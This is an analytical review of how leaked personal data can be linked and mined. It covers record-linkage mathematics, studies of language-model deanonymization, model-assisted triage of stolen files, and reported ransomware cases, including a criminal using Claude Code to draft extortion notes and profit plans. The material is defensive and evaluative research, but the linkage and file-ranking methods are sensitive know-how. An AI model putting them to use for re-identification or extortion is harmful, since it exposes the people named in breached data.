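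Suppose Alice's employer starts with a 10% suspicion that she has a certain condition, and he can learn nothing about her records from other patients' records. If every release about her has ε = 0.5, his suspicion can rise no higher than shown below.

| Releases | Total ε | Odds can rise by at most | Highest possible suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 times | 23% |
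| 10 | 5 | 148 times | 94% |

These figures are upper limits, and the employer may learn far less. But in the last row, even noisy releases eventually stop protecting Alice if organisations keep publishing them. The advantage over k-anonymity is that the privacy loss accumulates at a known rate. Ganta and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, and they prove that two looser versions of the definition also resist outside knowledge. A hospital can therefore limit what its own release adds without knowing what other hospitals have published.

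### What still applies to stolen data

None of these defences works on a file that criminals already have. Nobody can refuse or record their queries, and the Chinese Wall has no effect on someone who holds both companies' files. Differential privacy protects only data released through its noisy mechanism. A stolen table contains the exact records, so no finite ε describes the loss. Adding noise to another release about the same person doesn't protect anything the stolen table already reveals.

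The attacks, however, still work. Someone with two leaked payroll summaries, from before and after one employee left, can subtract the totals to get that employee's pay. Someone with two leaked customer files that use nicknames can narrow down a person's details by intersecting the files, as Alice's employer did. Neither Denning and colleagues nor Ganta and colleagues tested these attacks on breach data.

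Ashby and colleagues also describe work by T. Y. Lin that helps to attribute harm to particular leaks. Lin called a sensitive set *simple* if removing any item makes it harmless. Suppose the simple sets are {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. An owner can make all four harmless by withholding only A and F. With breach data, the same list shows which new leak would do the most damage. If everything except A and F is already circulating, a leak of F completes two sets, and a later leak of A completes the other two. An evaluator can therefore credit each leak with the sets it completes, though the result depends on the order of the leaks.

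Outside knowledge is also easier to handle in an experiment, because the evaluator chooses the files. *Detecting privacy leaks using corpus-based association rules* reports an experiment that combined the public Enron e-mail collection with the Web and looked for words that pointed to a sensitive topic. It measured inference by how often words occurred together, not by formal proof. A language model complicates such a test because it has knowledge from training, so an evaluator must also test what the model can answer without the files.

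Ashby and colleagues describe Denning and Morgenstern's score for an inference, which is the share of the uncertainty about a secret that the available data remove. It runs from 0, when the data reveal nothing about the secret, to 1, when they determine it. For example, if an aircraft has eight equally likely destinations, the uncertainty is three bits. If its fuel load fits only two of them, one bit remains, and the score is two thirds.

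Denning and Morgenstern recognised that their measure ignores the work involved. Someone could recover most encrypted messages by trying every possible key, so these messages score 1, even though nobody could finish the search in practice. This omission matters a great deal for language models, because the measure doesn't count the effort a model saves by joining Marta's three leaks in seconds. The leaks contain the same information whether a model or a clerk reads them, so the score is the same unless the model adds knowledge of its own.

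Garvey, Lunt and Stickel proposed accounting for effort by assigning a difficulty score to each assumption and each step of reasoning. An owner could then treat a channel as safe if using it took too much effort. That judgement holds only while the scores remain accurate. If a language model makes each step easier, a channel that was safe in 1991 because it took forty tedious steps may no longer be safe, even if no new data has leaked.

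## Linking records that belong to the same person

Most attacks on databases assume that the attacker can tell which rows concern the victim. Someone with a folder of leaked files has to work that out first. *Record linkage* is deciding whether records in different datasets belong to the same person. Public bodies do it routinely with statistical methods from the 1960s. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how the UK links people's records across prisons, probation and the courts. The baseline for judging what a language model adds should include these older methods.

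*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a linking method works. Precision is the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the method finds. Attackers who accept only the matches they are most confident in get high precision but low recall.

### Adding up the evidence

Fellegi and Sunter published the standard method in 1969. It compares two records field by field. For each field, it uses the probability *m* that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person, and the probability *u* that it agrees if they belong to different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the documentation for the free linkage program Splink, describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. Typing errors and house moves lower *m*. Sex has a high *u* because two strangers have the same sex about half the time.

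When a field agrees, the odds of a match rise by a factor of *m*/*u*. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm, log2(*m*/*u*), which they call the match weight. Each point of weight doubles the odds, and the weights of different fields can be added together.

In an invented example, an attacker has one row from a forum's leaked user table and wants to find the same person in a retailer's leaked file of 10 million customers. Exactly one row in that file belongs to the person, so the odds that any given row is the match start at about 1 to 10 million, a weight (the base-2 logarithm of the odds) of −23.3.

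| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/25,000 | 23,750 | 14.5 |
| First name | 0.9 | 0.005 | 180 | 7.5 |
| Postcode | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 1,600 | 10.6 |

Agreement on birth date and first name multiplies the odds that a row belongs to the same person by about 4.3 million, raising them to 0.43 to 1. A row that agrees on both is still more likely to belong to someone else. If the postcode also agrees, the odds rise to 684 to 1.

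Counting the expected coincidental matches gives the same answer. In a file of 10 million people, about two strangers will share the forum member's first name and birth date. Each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of also sharing the postcode, so a coincidental match on all three fields is very unlikely.

A field that disagrees counts against a match, with a weight of log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)). A different postcode lowers the score by only 2.3 points in this case, because people move. If the leaks are so far apart in time that half of all customers have moved, *m* falls to 0.5 and a different postcode lowers the score by only 1 point. A matching postcode also raises the score by less, and the same applies to other fields that go out of date.

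False fields do more damage. If the forum member gave the retailer a made-up birthday, the correct row would agree on name and postcode but not on birth date. Its odds would be about 1 to 700, so the attacker would discard it. Default values cause the opposite error, making the attacker too confident in a match. Suppose 2% of customers enter 1 January 1990 to avoid giving a real date. Agreement on that date multiplies the odds by only about 48, and a row that matches on all three fields has odds of 1.4 to 1. An attacker who used the ordinary *u* for birth dates would calculate odds of 684 to 1.

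The method also assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that once we know whether two records match, agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another. Real fields often violate this assumption. If the attacker added the customer's town, with an *m* of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.01, the calculated odds would rise ninetyfold. But nearly everyone who shares a postcode also shares a town, so the attacker would have learned almost nothing.

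### Unique people and named people

The best-known result about combining ordinary fields comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which used 1990 US census data to estimate that five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth made 87% of Americans unique. The share falls to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Sweeney explained the result by comparing the number of possible combinations with the number of people. One voter list covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates, which gives 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters.

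In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle repeated the calculation with 2000 census data and got 63%. That is still a majority, but anyone who quotes 87% today should also mention the lower figure.

To name the person behind a unique record, an attacker needs a second file that contains both the record's identifying fields and the name. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports a test of this by Sweeney's team on volunteers for a DNA research project. The team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of the 579 volunteers who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct, so precision was high but recall was only about 40%.

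In 2008 Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that records can be linked without demographic fields. Netflix had released film ratings without customers' names for a public competition, and they matched some customers' ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their program scored each candidate by the films the two records shared, and gave obscure films more weight because few strangers would have rated them. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, an obscure film has a low *u*. The program tolerated small differences in ratings and dates, and accepted the best candidate only if it scored well above the next one.

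Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave language-model agents the same task. They drew pools of 1,000 Netflix users and took between two and eight ratings from each target, changing about half of the ratings by a star and shifting the dates by up to three weeks. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method all found at least 97% of targets. With two, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 79% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53%. The 2008 method found 56% when it allowed dates to differ by up to two weeks, and 60% with a wider allowance. Ko and colleagues quote the 56% in their summary, but 60% is the fairer figure to compare with GPT-5's 79%, because the dates were up to three weeks out. For neat tables of ratings, a language model mainly saves the attacker from having to write the program.

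### Matching people by what they write

Narayanan and Shmatikov's method needs a table with columns to compare. Most of what people write online isn't in that form, and neither are the emails and reports in a document dump. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether language models could link people through such text. It used public posts and profiles, so applying its results to breach data is an extrapolation.

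Lermen and colleagues first experimented with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, removing names, account handles and personal web addresses but keeping details such as employers, cities and hobbies. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web for the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, for 67% recall at 90% precision, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each profile cost 1 to 4 dollars. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

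They also ran the agent on interviews, redacted to protect the participants, in which scientists described their work to an AI interviewer. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged nine of the names to be right but had no way to confirm this.

For the second experiment, the researchers built a system without web access to see what each step contributed. It started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The correct matches again came from users who had linked their two accounts themselves, and the researchers removed the links and names.

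1. **Extraction.** A language model condensed each user's posts into a short biography, and did the same for the LinkedIn profiles.
2. **Search.** Another model turned each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system kept the 100 users closest to each profile.
3. **Reasoning.** A cheap model chose the likeliest of the 100 or none of them, and a stronger model checked the chosen pair.
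4. **Calibration.** The stronger model gave each match a confidence score. Raising the minimum score gives fewer matches and a larger share of correct ones.

Lermen and colleagues compared the system with an adaptation of the Netflix method, which scored users on 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
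| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 0.1% to 45.1%, is a poor measure of uplift. The Netflix method was designed for ratings, and 332 coarse attributes leave out most of what makes a person recognisable. The comparison doesn't include a patient investigator or a better conventional text search, either of which might have scored far above 0.1%.

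The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is more useful because both systems had the same biographies and shortlists. Reasoning doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it tenfold at 99%. The search could already find people who resembled the target, but the reasoning step was much better at picking out the target among them.

The recall figures at 99% precision depend on very few errors. At 45.1% recall, the system made about 445 correct matches, so 99% precision allowed only four or five wrong ones. In a separate run that varied the pool size, the same method reached 33.0% recall at 99% precision with all 89,000 candidates.

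Results on Reddit were much weaker when the text held less information. The researchers took 9,781 users who had discussed films in both Reddit's main film forum and smaller ones, and treated each person's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The system could use only the films, with estimated ratings and dates, and nearly half of the users had just one film in common across both sets. At 99% precision, it linked the two accounts for 2.8% of users. Among users with ten or more films in common, it did so for 17%.

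A third test split users' whole comment histories into earlier and later halves, with a year's gap between them. The system could use hometowns, jobs and long-standing interests to link the halves, and did so for about a third of users at 99% precision.

### Who was in the test

People who share their LinkedIn page on Hacker News probably reveal more about their work than people who want to stay anonymous, and removing their names does not change what else they wrote. The Reddit tests avoid this problem but have another, because two halves of one account are likely to resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one.

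Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that wrong guesses should be no more common among ordinary users, so any match should still be reliable. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow. If the system made the same four or five errors on a more careful group but correctly identified only a tenth as many people, precision would drop from 99% to about 91%.

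The models had probably been trained on much of Hacker News and Reddit, which may also have distorted the results. Results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memorization was not the whole explanation. Still, a model is less likely to have been trained on a private document dump.

### Large pools and people who are not there

In the invented case, the odds of 684 to 1 depended on the size of the retailer's file, and with 100 million customers they would be 68 to 1. The calculation also assumed that the forum member was a customer. If the chance of that were only 1%, the odds in the original file would be about 7 to 1.

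Lermen and colleagues measured how recall changes with the size of the candidate pool. At 90% precision, the system with reasoning fell from 68% recall with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. They extended the trend to 100 million candidates and got 27%, but this assumes that a straight line continues far beyond the pool sizes they tested. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) proposes a two-parameter model for this kind of forecast.

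Missing people lower precision faster. Every LinkedIn profile in the main test had a true match somewhere in the pool, which an attacker with two unrelated leaks cannot count on. Let *π* be the share of people who have a match. Of those people, the attacker finds a share *t* and links a share *w* to the wrong person. Among everyone else, the attacker names somebody anyway for a share *f*. Then

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + *πw* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

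The table below uses invented rates, with *t* at 45% and both error rates at 0.5%.

| Share of people with a match | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

An attacker can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, on the split Reddit histories, their system would still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if one person in 10,000 had a match. This is the least well-supported number in the paper, because that precision requires the system to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people who have no match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Even with no errors among those 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as one in 1,700, in which case fewer than 2% of the system's matches would be correct.

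In late 2026, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues tried to find named people in Google search records that the company had anonymised to share with competitors, a test they reported in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*. The records came in fragments of at most three searches, and one month's data for 30 countries held 44.7 billion fragments. Nobody knew whose searches the data included. The team built profiles of 98,501 people, most of them from public event programmes, and used a language model to look for searches that matched.

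The model proposed 1,972 matches, and Google confirmed 93. Precision was 5.7%, excluding proposals that Google could neither confirm nor reject, and the team found 0.094% of its targets. When a person reviewed the model's proposals first, precision rose to 11.3%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study and has an interest in how it shares the data, though it did not choose the attacks.

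*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reported much higher precision using stronger evidence. The team simulated phone location records around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers, then had an agent try to identify each person from public sources. The agent named 19 people, 18 of them correctly, at an average cost of $2.24 per target. Very few people share both a home and a workplace, so the pair has an extremely low *u*. Both teams used current language models, and most of the gap between 6% and 95% precision probably comes from what the records contained.

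### Where leaked data need a language model

Breach data often contain email addresses, which are even better than home addresses for linking records. A perfect identifier has an *m* of 1 and a *u* of 0, and an email address comes close. *Pwned* (2018) looked up the email addresses of 5,000 Americans and found that they appeared in breaches 14,979 times, or about three times each. One exact search would therefore join about three leaks for an average person in that sample. *Might I Get Pwned* (2021) describes researchers grouping 1.3 billion leaked username and password pairs into 908 million users without a language model.

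People with several email addresses are not much harder to link. Nurmi and colleagues found that most victims of stealer malware had between one and five addresses. A stealer log lists a victim's addresses together, so it can connect leaks that contain different ones. Usernames alone can also link accounts with high precision, because people choose similar and distinctive names on different websites, according to *How Unique and Traceable are Usernames?* (2011).

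When records share no exact identifier, the older methods still work well if the records are tidy. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared two Fellegi–Sunter programs, fastLink and Splink, with EnsembleLink, a new program built on small language models. None of the data came from breaches. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100.

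| Task | fastLink | Splink | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who had moved, among one million records | 96.7 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| Names in six languages, matched to English | 5.5 | 3.7 | 75.9 |
| Summaries of US bills, matched to the bills | 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.8 |

The language models added almost nothing on the voter records, which gave each person's name and birth year in separate columns. They made a great difference for names in non-Latin scripts and for paragraphs, though part of that difference comes from the method chosen for comparison. Converting the names to Latin letters first raised the older approach's score to 35. Dasanaike also found that fastLink and Splink failed when first names and surnames had swapped columns, but an attacker who noticed the swap could correct it with a short program.

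A language model cannot make up for missing evidence. *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage* describes an attempt to link a cancer registry to insurance claims with so few fields in common that the Fellegi–Sunter method failed. The best alternative, a standard machine-learning method, reached 77% precision.

A lookup service can already join all three of Marta Lindqvist's records through the shop's order list. If that list had never leaked, a model could connect the fitness app's table to her employer's staff list only through some other clue, such as a note on one of her runs about finishing the month's payroll at a particular office. Such clues are most likely in emails, chat logs and scanned letters. Lermen and colleagues' results are most relevant to these kinds of text, although the researchers did not test leaked files.

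Once some records have been linked, a language model is more likely to add a wrong one. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a new record belonged to a company, and varied how many of the company's verified records the models saw. The records described French suppliers, not people. Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, wrongly accepted 4.5% of similarly named companies as matches when shown one verified record, and 36.8% when shown 16. All six open models became more lenient as they saw more verified records, as did two Claude models.

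One wrong match also made further wrong matches more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from a different company, then offered another record from that company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 55% of the time, against 31% when all four records were genuine. If models treat people's records similarly, a profile that includes one row about the wrong M. Lindqvist will tend to gain more of that person's rows. Older methods have a similar problem, because one false link can join two people's entire sets of records. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) reports that better ways of grouping the links cut such errors by up to 66% without a language model.

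Han and colleagues found that a stricter threshold, set on cases with known answers, kept most of the benefit of larger profiles with no detectable loss of precision. They found no such leniency with Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with a full street address was enough to identify the company. The errors appeared when each record was weak evidence by itself, which is also when an attacker has the most reason to use a language model.

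## Reading and ranking stolen files

Linking lets an attacker match records that belong to the same person, but much stolen data is not in records. A ransomware gang that copies an office server may leave with hundreds of thousands of emails, contracts, scans and spreadsheets. To make money from them, someone has to find the few that could hurt a person or a company. Until recently, gangs had only crude ways of making money from such files. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that they often just threatened to publish several gigabytes of possibly sensitive material.

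A language model can sort the stolen files. It reads them as text, or as images if it can process scans and photographs. The dump is usually far too big for a model to process at once, so the software feeds it in pieces, and the model records whom each piece concerns and whether it contains anything sensitive. This produces a much shorter list, which a model or a person can rank by how much damage each item would do, or by how much the victim might pay to keep it private. They can also use the same records to rank victims instead of files.

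A model that reads stolen files one at a time can miss the connections between them. Suppose someone steals the email archive of Marta Lindqvist's employer. In one email, she asks a friend at work to tell nobody about Thursday. Another has a clinic's invoice attached for an appointment that same day. A model that reads each email separately will probably flag the invoice but pass over the request, and so miss that she is hiding an illness from her managers, which is the fact a blackmailer would want. Missing context can also lead a model to report a secret that doesn't exist. If Thursday was a surprise party, a model that saw only the request might report an affair.

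Damaging files are also rare, so most of the files a model flags may be harmless. In a hypothetical dump of 100,000 files, 50 of which could do real harm, a model that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless files will return about 1,045 files, so its precision is only 4%. But a criminal can then find 45 of the 50 harmful files by reading about 1,000 files instead of 100,000. Low precision is therefore less of an obstacle here than in record linkage, as long as somebody checks the shortlist. If the criminal sends out threats without checking, most of them will be about harmless files.

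### Mining a company's emails

Carlini and colleagues tested models on the Enron collection, half a million emails to and from 150 employees of the failed energy company. The collection has been public for over twenty years, so applying the results to breach data is an extrapolation. The emails do resemble what a thief would take from a company's mail server, except that people emailed passwords more freely then than they do now.

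In the first test, the models searched for short secrets such as passwords, card numbers and US social security numbers. Carlini and colleagues compared them with a Google tool that companies use to find such data in their own files. The tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision just below 70%, and cost 1.50 dollars. A language model found more than 600, with a precision above 95%, but cost 60 to 100 dollars. They calculated that the model was worth the extra money if a thief could sell a password for more than 40 cents, assuming that removing the false ones cost nothing.

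The gap was wider on inputs the older software's designers had not planned for. The researchers translated 1,000 of the documents, half of which contained a password, into other languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin the older software found 21 passwords, less than a tenth of what it found in English, while the model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. A gang that cannot read its victims' language would gain a lot from using the model.

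The result was similar for scanned documents. In March 2025 the US government released 83,741 pages about the assassination of President Kennedy, some of them handwritten. A model returned 767 social security numbers from these scans, of which 708 were correct. Standard text-recognition software transcribed 369 of the numbers correctly, but the search tool the researchers ran on its output found only 142, because it relied on nearby words that the transcription had garbled or moved. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the list of correct numbers came from its own output and so excludes any it missed.

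The second Enron test is closer to blackmail. The researchers sorted the emails into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe everyone the employee wrote to. Without being told to look for affairs, the model concluded from one man's emails that he was married to one correspondent and having an affair with another, a colleague. It inferred the marriage from messages about groceries and errands, and the affair from flirting and arrangements to meet. Carlini and colleagues report that the conclusion was correct, and that no other model they tried could reach it reliably.

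This is one confirmed discovery, which is not enough to estimate how often the model makes false accusations. We also cannot calculate recall without a complete list of the employees' secrets. The emails, or articles about them, may have been in the model's training data.

An experiment on photos from one researcher's phone avoids that last problem, because the photos were private. A small open model described 540 photos one at a time, and Claude then summarised the descriptions. Together, the models recovered relatives' names, birth dates and addresses from scanned documents, and medical information from an invoice. They also worked out where the researcher had travelled, though location data stored in some photos could have revealed that without AI.

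The password results come from reading single documents better, not from aggregation. The affair and phone-photo results do involve combining items, but only from one mailbox or one phone. Carlini and colleagues argue that the model needed all of the man's emails together to discover the affair. They infer this from the model's answer, without the comparison that would isolate aggregation uplift, which is with a model that read the emails separately.

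### What a gigabyte costs

The same researchers also ran models on recordings of Enron phone calls and on a public collection of web images. The costs below are at early 2025 prices. The web image cost is calculated from their estimate of one cent per image.

| Material | Amount | Cost | What the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, short secrets | 500,000 emails | $60 to $100 | More than 600 passwords |
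| Enron emails, personal relationships | The same emails, in 150 sets | Several thousand dollars | One affair |
| Enron phone calls | 680 recordings, about 23 hours | Up to $15 | Three clearly incriminating conversations |
| Web images | 1 million | About $10,000 | 12 images with real financial details |

Finding an incriminating phone call cost about $5, while finding a useful web image cost more than $800, mainly because secrets were much rarer among the images. The model was also less accurate with images. It flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but 187 were harmless, many of them stock photos or pictures of mock credit cards. Only 12 were confirmed as financially sensitive, a precision below 6%, compared with more than 95% for passwords in emails.

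The cost of reading a gigabyte depends on what it contains. A gigabyte of plain text is about a billion characters, or roughly 250 million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading it once would cost 25 dollars. A gigabyte of phone photos is only a few hundred pictures, which would cost a few dollars at a cent each. Security-camera video costs nothing if the software skips it.

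Carlini and colleagues concluded that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expected falling prices to change that. They note that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found Enron passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 did at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price. They also argue that criminals can tolerate mistakes. If one attempt in ten fails because the model made something up, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the proceeds. That is true when a failed attempt has no further consequences for the attacker, but a gang that keeps threatening companies with documents it does not have may find it harder to get paid.

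### Extortion cases that Anthropic reported

AI developers can sometimes see criminals using their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' files.

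Claude also did much of the work after the theft. It pulled out thousands of individual records with addresses, medical details and financial information, and it analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. The demands were usually between 75,000 and 500,000 dollars, but occasionally higher. Claude wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's own financial figures and cited its industry's regulations. For some victims it drew up a "profit plan" that compared ways to make money from the files, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data, or threatening the individuals named in it.

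The data came from breaches, and the ranking covers both files and people. One of Anthropic's illustrations shows a plan that singles out an organisation's largest donors for separate threats. Anthropic wrote these illustrations to simulate the originals, so they are weaker evidence than the originals would be. Anthropic does not say how many of the 17 organisations paid, or whether the ransom amounts Claude suggested were any better than a criminal's guess.

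In another case from the same report, a criminal used Claude to analyse stealer logs and profile the victims. A model can search thousands of logs for the few that belong to someone with a company's bank login, without needing a list of every bank's web address.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, operators the company links to Russian state espionage used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also combined guest records stolen from hotel systems with data from the guests' devices to choose further targets, many of them connected with Ukraine. Anthropic does not say whether a model or a person combined the data.

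The case most relevant to old leaks involves a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. Working alone with Claude, the activist built a search platform and loaded it with tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and data from breaches of the justice system. The platform cross-referenced those leaks with files the activist had stolen, and let anyone search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Another operator in the report, a seller of stolen payment cards, merged several French leaks, including one with the bank account numbers of about 400,000 telecom customers, into a searchable service.

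In both cases, criminals used AI to help aggregate breach data, but apparently did not have a model read the files. The activist's platform put phone numbers and identity numbers into a standard form and then matched them, as older linkage software does. Claude wrote the platform's software, but it would work equally well if a person had written it. Criminals were already selling similar lookup services, so the uplift was in letting one person build one.

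### What ransomware gangs claim

TITAN, a ransomware group that surfaced in April 2026, advertises AI that reads stolen files as one of its main attractions. According to Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour* (2026), the group claims that its system sorts documents by sensitivity, detects false invoices and undeclared income, maps relationships between people and companies, and picks out the files that would do the most damage. It also offers ready-made reports to tax authorities and privacy regulators. According to Самусенко's Russian newspaper article *ИИ-вымогатели* (2026), TITAN also claims to calculate the largest ransom a victim can certainly pay.

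These are a criminal group's own claims, and nobody has independently tested them. TITAN recruits partners who carry out attacks and keep 90% of the ransom, so it has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware* also treats the claims as unverified and describes them as partly branding.

The speed is hard to believe if a language model reads everything. Seven hundred gigabytes of plain text an hour is about 49 million tokens a second, which would cost 17,500 dollars an hour at the invented price above and is far more than a gang's own servers could plausibly handle. Most stolen data is not plain text, so the figure could still be true if the system skips video and backups, or sorts most files with cheaper software and gives a model only a small share. In that case, 700 gigabytes is the amount of data the system takes in each hour, and readers can infer little from it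 about how much the model reads.

The Gentlemen, a much larger group whose private conversations leaked in May 2026, provide a contrast. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) counts about 332 published victims in the first five months of the year, which made the group the second most active of its kind. The group's administrator had used AI to write its control panel in three days. According to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), one member suggested renting computing power and having an open model go through hundreds of gigabytes of victims' data, partly to find further ways into their networks. The same member admitted, "I have no idea how to do that". Check Point Research concluded that the group had apparently not carried out the idea.

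People talking privately have less reason to boast than people advertising for partners, so the chats deserve more weight than TITAN's brochure. They are still incomplete, because Check Point Research obtained only about 44 megabytes of material, while the seller displayed a total of 16 gigabytes, and the conversations stop at the end of April. The group's partners have used AI since then. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reported in October 2026 that researchers had found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of The Gentlemen and another gang. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), the original account, describes an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem". This is strong evidence of AI in break-ins, but a count of messages does not show whether anyone used a model to sort stolen files.

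The Gentlemen, a criminal gang, could already combine leaked files without a language model. In April 2026 a British software consultancy announced that thieves had taken only "typical business data", such as contacts and contracts. The gang had stolen files that included a document about a migration project for a client in Turkey. It used the consultancy's files both before and during an attack on that client, although it first got in through a vulnerable network device. It then planned to tell the client that the consultancy was to blame, so that the client might sue. Check Point Research describes people doing all of this work. An evaluator who credits a model with similar work could therefore overstate the model's contribution, because a competent gang may manage without it, at least for a victim the gang has chosen to study.

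Victims have begun to receive the kind of document that TITAN advertises. Lawyers at Kennedys told Snape (2026, *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*) that established gangs had started sending AI-generated analyses of the stolen data and the legal trouble it could cause. One analysis quoted the maximum fines without considering what kind of data was involved. The lawyers do not know how the gangs produce these reports, and warn that some may be based on guesses about what data that type of company would normally hold. They say the practice is not yet widespread.

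An inaccurate report can still help thieves extort a company. In the first days after an attack, the company often does not know what was stolen, so it cannot tell a real finding from an invented one. It may pay, or alarm its customers with a notification that turns out to be wrong. A report can also help the company's investigators if it mentions a particular folder they can check.

### Hunt's objection

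Some experienced observers think people exaggerate AI's role in breaches. Hunt (2026), whose breach-notification service gives him an unusually wide view of stolen databases, wrote in *Weekly Update 525* in October that the evidence so far was "quite the opposite" of the hype. He had repeatedly seen recent breaches begin with young people phoning staff and tricking them into giving access, and he had seen none that AI orchestrated.

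France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, took a similar position earlier in the year. It knew of no attacks on French targets that had used AI, though it thought AI could plausibly make attacks more numerous and effective (ANSSI, 2026).

Good evidence contradicts the strongest version of this view, although none of it was written as a reply to Hunt. Anthropic's September report describes a breach of a software company in which the attackers went on to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers and login tokens from more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The report also mentions an attacker who used a stolen AI key to break into a French retail chain. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. It was the first of its kind that his company, Bitdefender,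 had investigated, which fits Hunt's impression that such cases were rare.

Hunt and Anthropic may be describing some of the same kinds of attack. The group in the software-company case also tricked employees by telephone. Someone who studies how the thieves got in will find the phone call. Anthropic can see how they used Claude, so it will find the AI agent that copied databases afterwards. The stolen database looks the same whether or not an AI copied it, so Hunt and ANSSI could have missed the use of AI even if they report accurately that they saw none.

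More importantly for old leaks, Hunt's argument covers how data gets out but not what criminals do with the files afterwards, which is where a model needs the least skill. An engineer whom Самусенко quotes says that breaking into a network and staying there is still difficult and AI has not radically simplified it, but that sorting stolen files has become easy because cheap tools for classifying documents are widely available. A teenager who gets in with a phone call could use a model to sort the files the same evening.

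A more modest scepticism fits the evidence better. Anthropic acknowledges that people still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them. Black Kite likewise calls AI a "force multiplier" for ransomware operators, not a substitute for them. If so, the models in these cases mostly reduced the time spent reading, and a person still decided which secret to use.

### What a case report can establish

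A case report can prove that a use occurs. Anthropic's reports are fairly strong evidence because the company can see what users asked Claude to do, rather than having to infer it from damage on a victim's computer. The August 2025 report makes it unreasonable to treat ransom demands based on a model's reading of stolen accounts as hypothetical.

Case reports are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. Anthropic writes that its cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. We cannot estimate what share of extortion works this way from seventeen victims of one criminal. Dramatic cases can make misuse look more capable than it usually is, but Anthropic also misses cases because it sees only the use of its own models. Members of The Gentlemen discussed running an unrestricted open model on rented or private machines, where no developer would be watching. If gangs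 sort their most sensitive files that way, the cases that developers publish will leave out much of the practice.

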